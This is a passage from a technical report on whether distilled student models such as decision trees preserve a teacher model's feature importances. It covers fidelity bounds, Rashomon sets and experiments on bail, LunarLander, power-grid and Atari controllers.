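Fidelity does constrain importances under some conditions. The argument is simplest for a measure that Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built from a feature's chance of being "pivotal". They replace the feature's value with an independent random draw and check whether the output changes. Averaged over inputs, this gives

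$$I_j(M)=P\big[M(X)\ne M(X^{(j)})\big],$$

where X⁽ʲ⁾ is the input X with feature j taken from another input chosen at random. This is permutation importance with the model's own unshuffled action as the reference.

Let e be the teacher and student's rate of disagreement on real inputs, which is one minus fidelity, and let e_j be their rate of disagreement on inputs with feature j shuffled. Then

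$$|I_j(T)-I_j(S)|\le e+e_j.$$

This is because, when the shuffle changes the teacher's action but not the student's, the two models must disagree either before or after the shuffle, and the probability of that is at most e + e_j. The teacher's importance can therefore exceed the student's by no more than this amount, and swapping the roles gives the same limit in the other direction. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) proved the bound for models with two outputs. Its proof subtracts outputs coded as 0 and 1, which doesn't work for more than two actions. The argument above, which is new here, depends only on whether two actions match.

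In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, the gap in importance equals the bound. Shuffling x₂ changes the teacher's action half the time and never changes the student's, so the gap is 0.5. The models always agree on real inputs but disagree on half of the shuffled ones, so the bound is also 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

If feature j is independent of the other features, shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of inputs. Then e_j equals e and the bound is 2e, so a student with 99% fidelity has importances within 0.02 of its teacher's. If the feature is correlated with others, shuffling creates combinations that rarely or never occur, and ordinary fidelity doesn't measure agreement on them. Sen and colleagues illustrate this with credit applicants whose incomes rise with age. Classifiers that use only income, only age or a mixture of the two make nearly the same decisions about real applicants,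 but they disagree about a young applicant with a high income.

They also prove a general version. Suppose a region of the input space contains at most 1% of real inputs, but shuffling feature j moves 40% of inputs into it from outside. Then for any two-output teacher there is a model with at least 99% fidelity whose importance for feature j is 0.2 or more, even if the teacher's output does not depend on that feature. To prove this, they construct a model that copies the teacher outside the region and assigns outputs inside it by coin toss. Each input that shuffling moves into the region then has a 50% chance of changing its output, so the average importance over all possible tosses is at least 0.4/2 = 0.2. At least one set of tosses must give an importance equal to or above that average.

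Even when features are independent, the bound is loose if fidelity is low. The power-grid tree built by Dmitruka and Freivalds matched its teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so e = 0.217 and the bound would permit a gap of 0.434. With an independent feature, the models must disagree both before and after the shuffle at least e² of the time, and allowing for this overlap lowers the limit to 2e − e², or 0.387. Large gaps are easy to construct. Suppose a student always chooses one action and its teacher switches to another when feature j is in the top 21.7% of its values. Fidelity is 78.3%, but the importance of j is 0 for the student and 2 × 0.217 × 0.783 = 0.34 for the teacher. In a real grid, line loads also depend on how the elements are connected, so the features aren't independent and the gap for that tree could exceed 0.434.

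An analyst usually sees only the student's importances, but can use the same bound to tell when their ranking carries over to the teacher. Each importance can be off by at most 2e, so if two independent features differ in importance by more than 4e in the student, their order must be the same in the teacher. This guarantee requires a difference above 0.04 at 99% fidelity and above 0.868 at 78.3%.

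Normalised importances need more care, because dividing by a small total magnifies the differences. If A is the teacher's total importance, half the summed absolute difference between the normalised lists satisfies

$$H(p,q)\le \frac{1}{A}\sum_j |I_j(T)-I_j(S)|.$$

With four independent features, 99% fidelity and A = 0.5, H is at most 0.16. If A is 0.1, the limit rises to 0.8, which guarantees very little. These consequences for rankings and normalised lists are also original to this report.

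An analyst who can run both models on shuffled inputs can measure e_j, but can also compute the teacher's importance directly and so doesn't need the bound. The bound is more useful in training, since a student that also learns the teacher's outputs on shuffled inputs should have a smaller e_j. Sen and colleagues tested a version of this on three datasets about income, arrests and loans. They trained one model on the full data and another on a biased subset, then repeatedly shuffled a feature, had the first model label the resulting inputs, and retrained the second on them. The second model's importances moved towards the first's for logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, and accuracy on the original data did not fall. In the logistic-regression runs, adding the same number of newly labelled inputs without shuffling had no significant effect on the importances.

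### What fidelity guarantees when features are correlated

Ordinary fidelity still sets a minimum importance for some correlated features. Let ε_R(j) be the lowest rate of disagreement with the teacher that any model without feature j can achieve. Then

$$I_j(S)\ge \varepsilon_R(j)-e.$$

Fixing feature j at a single value turns the student into a model that doesn't use the feature. For at least one value, this model disagrees with the original student at most I_j(S) of the time, and so with the teacher at most I_j(S) + e of the time. By definition, its disagreement with the teacher is at least ε_R(j), so I_j(S) + e ≥ ε_R(j). The same reasoning applied to the teacher gives I_j(T) ≥ ε_R(j).

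In the 100-state cart-pole example, the best rule that ignores the pole's angle pushes left when velocity is low and right when it is high. It gets 10 states wrong, so ε_R is 0.10, and any student with 98% fidelity must have an importance of at least 0.08 for angle. For duplicated features, ε_R is 0, so fidelity guarantees no minimum importance. In practice, an analyst would estimate ε_R(j) by training a model without the feature. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because a better model without the feature might exist.

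Changing the measure gives another guarantee. Fisher and colleagues define conditional importance, which exchanges a feature's values only between inputs that match on all the other features. The shuffled inputs then have the same distribution as the real ones, so the gap between teacher and student is at most 2e, however strong the correlations are. (The application to distillation is new here.) But conditional importance counts only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example it is zero for both features in both models, so the lists agree but don't show which feature either model uses.

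### The same question for SHAP values

SHAP values usually explain a numerical output, such as the probability of an action, so their guarantee depends on the size of the error instead of the rate of disagreement. Suppose the student's output is within ε of the teacher's on every possible input. SHAP values are linear, which means that the teacher's values minus the student's are the SHAP values of the difference between the two models, g = T − S. When only some features are known, the expected value of g is an average of numbers between −ε and ε. Revealing one more feature can change that average by at most 2ε. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such changes, so

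$$|\phi_j^T(x)-\phi_j^S(x)|\le 2\varepsilon.$$

Global importances, computed by averaging the absolute values of the attributions over inputs, also differ by at most 2ε. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove that the Euclidean distance between the two full attribution vectors is at most 2√d·ε for d features. They name accurate distillation as a case where attributions should stay similar.

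The factor of two is necessary. With a single feature, a student's output could be ε too low at the input in question and ε too high almost everywhere else, which would make its average output nearly ε too high.

The requirement that the models' outputs be close on every possible input is hard to meet. The football tree described earlier had an RMSE of 0.005 against its network. If that had been the largest error on any input, every SHAP value would have been within 0.01 of the network's, but it was an average over test data. The common way of computing SHAP values fills in unknown features from other inputs, which creates the same unrealistic mixtures as shuffling. Lin and colleagues give a bound that accounts for these mixtures. Suppose two models with outputs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.02 on realistic inputs, and 90% of the mixtures are realistic. Their expected outputs for a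 given set of known features can then differ by up to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, and a SHAP value by up to twice that.

Conditional SHAP values avoid the mixtures by filling in unknown features only with values that occur alongside the known ones. Lin and colleagues show that if two models' outputs are close on the data, their conditional SHAP values are close too. In the two-feature example at the input (1, 1), the ordinary method assigns 0 and 0.5 to the teacher's features and 0.5 and 0 to the student's. The conditional method assigns 0.25 to each feature in both models, because knowing either value reveals the other.

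So the conditional values match, but they assign importance to x₁, which the teacher ignores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether this is a strength or a flaw. For an analyst who wants to know which inputs the network uses, it is a flaw, because two models that agree on the data get the same values whichever inputs they rely on. Conditional values are also hard to estimate. A simple approach averages the model's outputs over recorded inputs that match the known features, but if every recorded value is unique, each input matches only itself and all features get equal credit. Yeh and colleagues add that even exact conditional values can be manipulated through the model's behaviour on very rare inputs. This is compatible with the bound, which requires the two models' outputs to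 be close on rare inputs as well as common ones.

Matching actions is a weaker condition than matching numerical outputs. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients, the slopes of the output that many attribution methods for neural networks use. They start with almost any smooth, bounded function and shift it up or down within each region where the original classifier gives one label, so that its sign matches that label. The shift doesn't change the slopes, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along each boundary. Perfect fidelity on actions, including on shuffled inputs, therefore guarantees an identical I_j, which depends only on the actions, but guarantees nothing about gradient attributions.

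Black and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy on a credit-risk dataset shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. This illustrates that networks can perform similarly but have different feature importances. However, these networks were trained on the same task rather than to imitate one another, so the result doesn't measure how much importances differ after distillation.

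### All the students that fit equally well

A distillation run returns one student, but many others might have fitted the teacher just as closely. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose expected loss is within ε of a reference model's. Model class reliance is the range between a feature's lowest and highest importance across that set.

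Their definition uses true labels. For distillation, the teacher's outputs take the place of the labels, and the set contains every student in a class F that is faithful enough:

$$\mathcal{R}_T(\varepsilon)=\{S\in F: P[S(X)\ne T(X)]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The range for feature j then runs from the smallest I_j(S) in the set to the largest. Lakkaraju and Bastani's example shows how wide it can be. Let F contain the students that output 1 when w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ ≥ 0, with w between 0 and 1. They all have a fidelity of 1, because the weighted sum equals x₁ on every real input. The importance of x₂ is

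$$I_2(S_w)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1-w}{w},$$

which is 0 at w = 1, 0.25 at w = 0.5, and 0.5 in the limit at w = 0. If F contains every possible function, the range is from 0 to 1. To reach 1, a student can copy the teacher when the features match and output the opposite of what x₁ indicates when they don't, so that shuffling x₂ always changes its action. Fidelity can't help choose between any of these students.

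The width of the range depends on the model class. Saves and colleagues warn that surrogates with entirely different mathematical foundations, such as tree ensembles and kernel methods, can be equally accurate yet give completely different attributions. Fisher and colleagues note that redundant features widen the range, because a model can predict well by relying on any one of them.

The range can also be informative about a teacher that nobody can inspect. COMPAS is a proprietary system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues fitted a flexible class of models to its published scores and computed the range of reliance on race, sex and possible proxies for them. That range must include COMPAS's true reliance if at least one of the well-fitting models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did, even if COMPAS itself was outside the class. They concluded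 that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. I find this more defensible than reading importances from a single surrogate, though no fidelity score can confirm that the range includes such a model.

Researchers can now list every near-optimal tree in some classes of small trees, but the list depends heavily on the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a dataset of 124 examples 500 times, and the number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 among the good trees, suggesting that a good tree could do without it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, suggesting that every good tree needs it. Distillation has an advantage here because a teacher can label as many inputs as the analyst collects. More inputs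 would steady the range but would not narrow it if the features are redundant.

### What a tree adds

The number of leaves in a tree also affects which of these students the analyst gets. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, so it can use at most L − 1 features. With 8 leaves and 20 inputs, at least 13 features get an importance of zero, regardless of their importance in the teacher. By the disagreement bound, such a feature can have an importance of up to e + e_j in the teacher.

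Each split in a tree also tests a single feature, while a network can combine several. A tree can therefore match a network's outputs closely and still have different importances, as the following example, new to this report, shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, and let the teacher output 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The teacher weights both features equally, and each has a permutation importance of 0.25. A tree with the single test x₁ ≥ 0 has a fidelity of 97.7%, but its importances are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

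Growing the tree does little to correct its Gini importances. Before the first split, the labels are evenly divided, so the impurity is 0.5. After it, 2.3% of the examples on each side have the minority label, which leaves an impurity of 0.044. The first split, on x₁, therefore removes 91% of the impurity. Even if later splits reproduce the teacher perfectly, x₁ keeps at least 91% of the normalised importance and x₂ gets at most 9%.

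The feature that CART greedily picks for the root split gets this advantage. Because the two features are equally good on average, the pick depends on chance differences in the recorded sample, and another sample could reverse the ranking with no change in fidelity. Refitting the tree on several samples would reveal this instability. But if the teacher gave x₁ slightly more weight than x₂, then with enough data every tree would split on x₁ first, and refitting would not reveal that the trees exaggerate a small difference.

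*CASHomon Sets* (2026) has evidence that small trees tend towards such extremes. On one prediction task, most of the near-optimal sparse trees gave a feature about prior offences an importance close to either zero or one. In a set of good models of several types, mainly boosted trees and neural networks, the feature's importance clustered between 0.25 and 0.6. All of these models learned from true labels, so the comparison is not between students and a teacher. Greedy splitting probably isn't the cause here, since the set covers near-optimal trees in general, not just the one a greedy search would find. More likely, a small tree has little room for a second feature that repeats most of the information in the first.

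An analyst can check for such a substitute by refitting the tree without its top feature. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, a tree with a single split and no access to x₁ splits on x₂ and has the same fidelity, 97.7%. The original split is therefore evidence that the teacher responds to x₁ or something closely correlated with it, but not that it responds to x₁ in particular.

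## Experiments in which the teacher's reasoning is known

The proofs above show which mistakes a faithful student could make. To find out which occur in practice, researchers need a teacher whose reliance on each feature is already known, so that they can check the student's importances against it. Ordinary trained networks don't meet this requirement, so researchers have used scoring rules and controllers written by hand, random forests whose splits a program can list, and small networks that convert exactly into trees.

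### Scoring rules

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) started with a published rule for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops with the rule and trained an additive student model on the scores, using 40 features. An additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

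This test was favourable because the teacher is itself a sum of separate terms, so the student could copy it exactly, and because no other features could replace the three that mattered. When both conditions hold, a student that matches the teacher perfectly must also have the same weights.

Tan and colleagues' second teacher was a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data have 16 features, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The student gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which include race and sex. They also trained a model of the same type on real outcomes, and it did give importance to the features the score doesn't use. Those features' lack of importance in the student therefore came from the teacher rather than the task.

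Not every method passes this test. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) calculates influence directly from recorded scores. On the Chicago data, it often gave significant influence to the date of a person's latest contact with the police, which the score doesn't use. The paper attributes this to correlation between used and unused features. A student fitted to all the features at once can avoid this error, but only if the data include the score's real inputs, because a feature that merely correlates with those inputs adds little once they are in the model.

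### The bail study

In their bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each defendant. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

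Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a teacher from nested if–then rules that use race and gender but neither of the wanted features. One rule, for example, labels African American men who don't pay rent as risky. The teacher correctly classified 83.28% of the defendants in the test set. They fitted three student models to its outputs, each with different instructions about the four features. They then randomly assigned 41 of the law students to see either the teacher or one of the student models, and asked each participant whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

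| Model shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Participants who trusted the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | used | not used | – | 9.1% |
| Student 1 | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Student 2 | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Student 3 | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the differences are large. Participants' reasons were mostly about race and gender. A warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, did not prevent the effect.

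Fidelity was a poor indicator of whether a student used the right features. Student 3 got all four features wrong, yet it matched the teacher more often than Student 1, which got two wrong. Even Student 2, the most faithful, used two features that the teacher does not use. Its fidelity was 0.7 percentage points higher than Student 3's, a difference of about 56 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test set.

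However, Lakkaraju and Bastani imposed these choices. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender to keep those features out of a student, and they rewarded the fitting algorithm for including the features they wanted. The study therefore shows that misleading students are possible on real data, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary distillation produces them.

The six remaining participants could explore several students of the same teacher, including ones that described its behaviour separately by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the teacher. The sample is very small, but it suggests that comparing several students can reveal behaviour that is not visible in a single one.

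### Random forests, with no imposed omissions

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) examines students that choose their own features. It compares 12 ways of simplifying a teacher, a random forest of 500 trees, on 11 simulated tasks, each repeated 100 times. Some of the methods distil the forest's predictions, while others reuse its trees or rules. The team measured how closely each simplified model matched the forest in its predictions and in its choice of variables.

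Surrogates often matched the forest's predictions well but its variables poorly, or the reverse. In one task, the label depends on an exclusive-or of two of the 20 variables. RuleFit, which combines if–then rules with linear terms, came closest to the forest's predictions on this task, but the variables it used had low similarity to the forest's. Linear regression did the same on tasks with linear effects. On two of the regression tasks, the forest's most typical tree, used as a surrogate, matched the forest's variables best and its predictions worst.

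Some of the mismatch comes from limits on tree size. Most of the student trees had to keep at least 10% of the training data in every leaf, so they had at most ten leaves and nine splits, while several tasks had 100 variables.

Researchers who generate the data know which variables affect the outcome, but the teacher may use others. In one simulated task, 8 variables affected the outcome and 92 were noise. The typical tree matched the forest's use of variables best, and it used all 92 noise variables. Node harvest, a rule-based method, found 87.5% of the real variables and used no noise variables. Scoring students against the rule that generated the data would favour node harvest, which describes the data better, even though the typical tree describes the forest better.

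### A hand-written controller

A single student's importances are also hard to trust if another training run would have given different ones. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2020) tested this on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight input features. The teacher was a hand-written controller, rewritten as a decision tree so that its importances could be calculated in the same way as the students'.

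The students were soft decision trees. Each node takes a weighted sum of all the features, w·x, and converts it into a probability of going left. Ding and colleagues calculated the importances for a state x in three ways, where t runs over the nodes on the most probable path, $p_t$ is the probability of the branch taken and y is the tree's output:

$$I(x)=\sum_t w_t,\qquad I(x)=\sum_t p_t(x)\,w_t,\qquad I(x)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}.$$

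The first measure adds up the weights along the path. The second gives more influence to nodes where the decision is clear. It reduces to the first when the probabilities are close to 1, as most of them were. The third is the gradient. Averaging over the states in an episode gives a global importance.

They first varied the depth, using the summed weights. Trees of depth 3, 5 and 7 had fidelities of 87.35%, 95.23% and 97.50%, but their importances differed markedly from one another and from the teacher's. In this comparison each tree controlled its own landing, so some of the difference could come from the trees visiting different states.

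A second comparison removed that problem by calculating every tree's importances on the same states, recorded from one of the teacher's landings. Three trees of depth 5, trained with identical settings, had fidelities of 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79%. Their importances still differed considerably under all three formulas. Ding and colleagues judged the differences from graphs and did not calculate a measure of agreement.

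The first two formulas have a flaw that could exaggerate the disagreement. Reversing the sign of every weight in a node and swapping its two branches leaves the tree's outputs unchanged, but it reverses that node's contribution to the sum. Two runs could therefore learn the same function and get different importances. The gradient doesn't have this problem, so the differences measured with it are more convincing evidence.

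In separate runs, Ding and colleagues also measured the distance between trees by matching each node's weights to the most similar node weights in the other tree. They included their own cascading trees, in which one soft tree combines the raw features into a few new features and a second tree uses those to choose an action.

| LunarLander students | Fidelity | Distance to another student | Distance to the teacher | Distance to a random tree |
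|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 4 | 85.4% | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Cascading, depth 2+2 | 88.2% | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Cascading, depth 3+3 | 90.4% | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The students were closer to one another than to the teacher, and about as far from the teacher as from random trees. Trees can compute similar functions with very different weights, so this doesn't prove that the students' importances were equally far off. But it gives reason not to treat agreement among students as evidence that they are right about the teacher. On cart-pole, a simpler task, the distance between students was only 0.07 to 0.21, but there was no teacher in tree form to compare them with.

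Soft trees are also hard to read, because every node uses every feature. Keeping only the largest weight in each node makes them readable but much less faithful to the teacher. On cart-pole, this cut the fidelity of depth-3 soft trees from 94.5% to 50.0%, no better than guessing between the two actions.

Ordinary trees vary between runs too. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), distilling the same random forest 100 times gave almost 100 different six-layer trees, though two trees counted as different even if they differed only in a threshold. To reduce this variation, the teacher labels more artificial inputs until the choice of split is statistically clear. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) applies a similar remedy to a breast cancer dataset, with up to 100,000 inputs. The share of 100 repetitions that produced the most common arrangement of features rose from 11%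 to 94%.

This makes the student reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it represents the teacher correctly. The dominant breast cancer tree splits first on "worst radius" and then on "worst perimeter". These measurements carry nearly the same information, so the tree may exaggerate a small difference between them, as in the earlier example with two correlated features.

### Trees that equal the network

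An exact copy of the teacher would remove imitation error. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, a method that converts a network into a decision tree. The tree's outputs match the network's exactly for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off for any input, and once that pattern is fixed, the network's output is a linear formula of its input. The tree tests the units one by one, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern.

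Take a network with two inputs, two units and the output 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its tree has four leaves:

| x₁ + x₂ > 0? | x₁ − x₂ > 0? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3x₁ + x₂ |
| yes | no | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| no | yes | x₁ − x₂ |
| no | no | 0 |

Monke and colleagues compute two scores for each feature from the formula in the leaf that an input reaches. The effect is the feature's weight, and the contribution is that weight times the feature's value. The input (3, 1) reaches the first leaf, where the effects are 3 and 1 and the contributions are 9 and 1. The input (1, 3) reaches the second leaf, where both effects are 2 and the contributions are 2 and 6.

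The effects are the gradient of the network's output, which standard software can calculate without building a tree. As described earlier, gradients can differ between a surrogate and its teacher even when their actions match, so the effects can differ too.

Monke and colleagues treat these scores as the ground truth and test SHAP and LIME against them. On the function |x|, SHAP matched the contributions after a correction for its baseline, while LIME's values depended on its settings. On real regression datasets, the typical difference between RENTT's contributions and the other methods' scores was 1.5 to 5.5 times the average size of the scores. For classification, it was 17 to 104 times.

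SHAP measures a feature's contribution from the average input and RENTT measures it from zero, so these figures don't show that SHAP is wrong by that much. The feature that received a SHAP value of 6 in the earlier linear example would get 3 × 4 = 12 from RENTT, and each value is correct for its baseline. Monke and colleagues chose not to adjust for this difference. For classifiers, RENTT also leaves out the final step that turns scores into probabilities, so its contributions may be in different units from those of the other methods.

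The same applies to global importances. For the function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, RENTT gave the first two features effects of 4 and 1. Shapley effects, a global measure, gave 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output, which depends on squared weights, so they should give a ratio near 16 to 1, although Monke and colleagues call the result a misrepresentation. RENTT's own global scores count every leaf equally, however few inputs reach it, so adding a unit that has no influence on the output can change the scores by splitting leaves.

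Monke and colleagues also ran the same importance methods on each network and on its equivalent tree. BreakDown, a method related to SHAP, gave scores that differed by more than 200% between the two on three classification datasets. BreakDown uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so identical outputs should give identical scores. Monke and colleagues conclude that the methods depend on how a model is implemented, but a more likely cause is some difference in the set-up, such as using probabilities for one model and raw scores for the other. Whatever the cause, if a comparison finds large differences between a network and its exact copy, we can't learn much from it about a distilled student.

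The exact trees are also too large to read. Each level tests one unit, so n ReLU units can produce up to 2ⁿ leaves. RENTT keeps only the branches that recorded inputs reach, but even the network for |x|, a function with two straight pieces, became a tree with 39 nodes. Other networks with 12 hidden units gave trees with 48 to 398 nodes. A network with 96 hidden units, trained to predict forest types from 54 features, gave 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every example in the dataset. Each test in these trees can involve all the features, so even a short path is hard to follow. Removing the unused branches also limits the guarantee, because a new input may need a branch that the tree doesn't have, and the analyst must then add it from the original network.

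## Trees compared with their teachers on the same measure

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which features matter, but an analyst can still apply one importance measure to both the network and its student, on the same inputs, and compare the results. Studies of control policies rarely do this. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted trees to game-playing networks and used the trees to compute feature importances for the networks. They checked the trees' interpretations against earlier interpretable models and in a survey of people. An advantage of their method is that it first turns the screen image into a few variables designed to be independent of one another. High fidelity limits the gap in permutation importance between network and tree when the variables are independent.

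### A network and a tree that control a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds computed the same measure for teacher and student. Their simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. A controller can relieve an overloaded line by moving equipment between busbars, the conductors that join equipment at a substation. This changes the routes that power can take. The controller chooses among 219 such actions every five minutes.

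The teacher was a network trained for 200,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. To build the training set, Dmitruka and Freivalds ran the teacher and kept only the states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each of these, they drew three actions at random from the teacher's probabilities, so one state could appear with up to three different labels. They then fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees.

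They measured fidelity against the teacher's most probable action and counted how often the student's action was among the teacher's three most probable. To measure performance, they ran each controller through 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each.

| Controller | Fidelity | In teacher's top three | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Full-length episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | – | – | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
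| Teacher | – | – | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

Both students did better than the teacher. The tree's lead in mean reward is about three standard errors if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent samples, so chance in the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain it.

The teacher relied most on line loads, while the tree relied most on topology (which busbar each piece of equipment is connected to). The forest also relied most on topology and had the same top feature as the tree. Topology variables also rank high in the tree's Gini importances, where the top 20 includes 14 of them and two line loads. The grid has 57 topology variables (one for each generator, load and line end) out of about 174 inputs, so 20 inputs chosen at random would include about seven topology variables and two line loads.

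The fidelity figures are harder to interpret because the study has no baseline for a student that ignores its inputs. The large leaf mentioned earlier, which holds 89.6% of the tree's samples, always chooses action 147. A student that chose action 147 in every state would therefore agree with the tree at least 89.6% of the time. The tree disagrees with the teacher in 21.7% of states, so this student would disagree with the teacher in at most 10.4% + 21.7% = 32.1% of states. Its fidelity would be at least 67.9%, higher than the forest's, even though it uses no features.

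This calculation is new to this report. It assumes that the leaf covers a similar share of the test states and that it really is a leaf. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe it from a plot of the tree's top three levels, where a node that splits again lower down could look like a leaf. If both assumptions hold, all the tests in the tree, which are what its importances describe, together add at most 10.4 percentage points of fidelity.

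### Why the importances might have shifted

Part of the explanation may be that the teacher had not finished learning. At the end of training, its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, was about 1.40, equivalent to an even choice among four actions. When several actions are nearly tied, a small change in a line load can change which one ranks first, which would give line loads a high permutation importance in the teacher. The tree might miss such changes. In nearly all the states where the tree disagreed with the teacher, it chose the teacher's second or third choice, which fits this explanation.

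The sampled labels would make close decisions even harder to learn. If the teacher gives its most probable action a 50% chance, about half the labels recorded for that state will be other actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest's fidelity was low because it smoothed over inconsistent labels, while the smaller tree predicted the most common ones. The forest may instead have memorised noise. Its trees have 954 leaves on average, and in a leaf with few samples, one randomly drawn label can determine the predicted action.

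Filtering the states could also have reduced the students' use of line loads. When every state has a heavily loaded line, the loads vary less and so are less useful for telling states apart. But if the importances were computed on filtered states, the filter would tend to reduce the teacher's measured reliance on line loads too, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

I suspect the main reason is that topology variables record the controller's earlier actions, but the study doesn't test this. For example, a controller might look only at the load on one line. While the line is overloaded, it gives command A, which moves a piece of equipment to busbar 2. Otherwise, it gives command B, which moves the equipment back to busbar 1. The busbar setting therefore shows the previous command. If overloads and calm periods each last 20 steps, that command is the same as the current one in 19 steps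 out of 20. A tree that tests only the busbar setting would then have a fidelity of 95%, even though the controller doesn't use that setting.

Such a tree would fail as a controller because it would repeat its first command forever. In the real study, however, repeating one command may have been a good strategy. If action 147 assigns equipment to fixed busbars, choosing it again changes nothing, and a student that nearly always chooses it keeps the grid in one arrangement. That could explain why the tree and the forest survived for almost the same number of steps over 100 episodes (472,802 and 472,804) despite their different fidelities.

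Several additional runs would help to separate these explanations:

- A controller that always chooses action 147 would show how much of the students' reward comes from that one action.
- The teacher could always take its most probable action. Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute part of the students' advantage to the teacher's random choices, and this run would measure that part.
- A tree fitted without the topology variables would show whether line loads alone can support the same fidelity.
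- DAgger would add states in which the load has changed but the busbar setting has not, labelled with the teacher's action.

The study also has only one teacher. Black and colleagues found that networks trained on the same credit risk task can have quite different top features, so a second PPO network might have differed from the first as much as the tree did. The forest and the tree learned from the same filtered states and sampled labels, so the forest isn't an independent check on the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds compare the importances in charts and don't calculate a rank coefficient, so the size of the disagreement below the top features is unclear. Shuffling also breaks the physical link between topology and line loads, which affects the importances of all three models.

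Dmitruka and Freivalds do not think the shift is necessarily a flaw. Grid operators already think about which equipment is connected to which busbar, so they may find the tree's rules easier to check than a network that responds to continuous loads. But they warn that such rules might generalise poorly when the same topology occurs under different electrical conditions. In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

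The argument supports replacing the network with the tree. Operators who do so can read the tree's importances as a description of the controller they are running. But an engineer who kept the PPO network in service and used the tree's importances to explain it would wrongly expect the network to respond mainly to topology.

### Fidelity and reward in games

The grid students' high reward is not evidence that they captured the teacher's policy. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which fidelity and reward move in opposite directions, and the same happens in experiments with games.

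SILVER, which Peilang Li, Umer Siddique and Yongcan Cao introduced in 2025, uses the teacher's SHAP values to choose a student's training data. It computes a vector of SHAP values for each state, groups the vectors into one cluster per action, and fits a linear formula to the states near the boundaries between clusters. The original method worked only for tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* by labeling each boundary state with the action the teacher would take there.

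Tests of the extended method used two Atari games, with 16 features that a network extracted from the screen. The students had very little data, with one boundary state for each pair of action clusters. This gave 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18. On Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic-regression student of a PPO teacher reached 82.9% fidelity but earned low rewards. On RoadRunner, a tree that imitated a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, had only 54.7% fidelity but slightly outperformed its teacher.

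Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary states and fitted students to every state and action recorded over 1,000 episodes. On LunarLander, the simulated landing task, they compared students of three teachers. The third, A2C (advantage actor-critic), learns a policy together with an estimate of how good each state is. The figures are each student's return, or total reward, as a percentage of its teacher's:

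| Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
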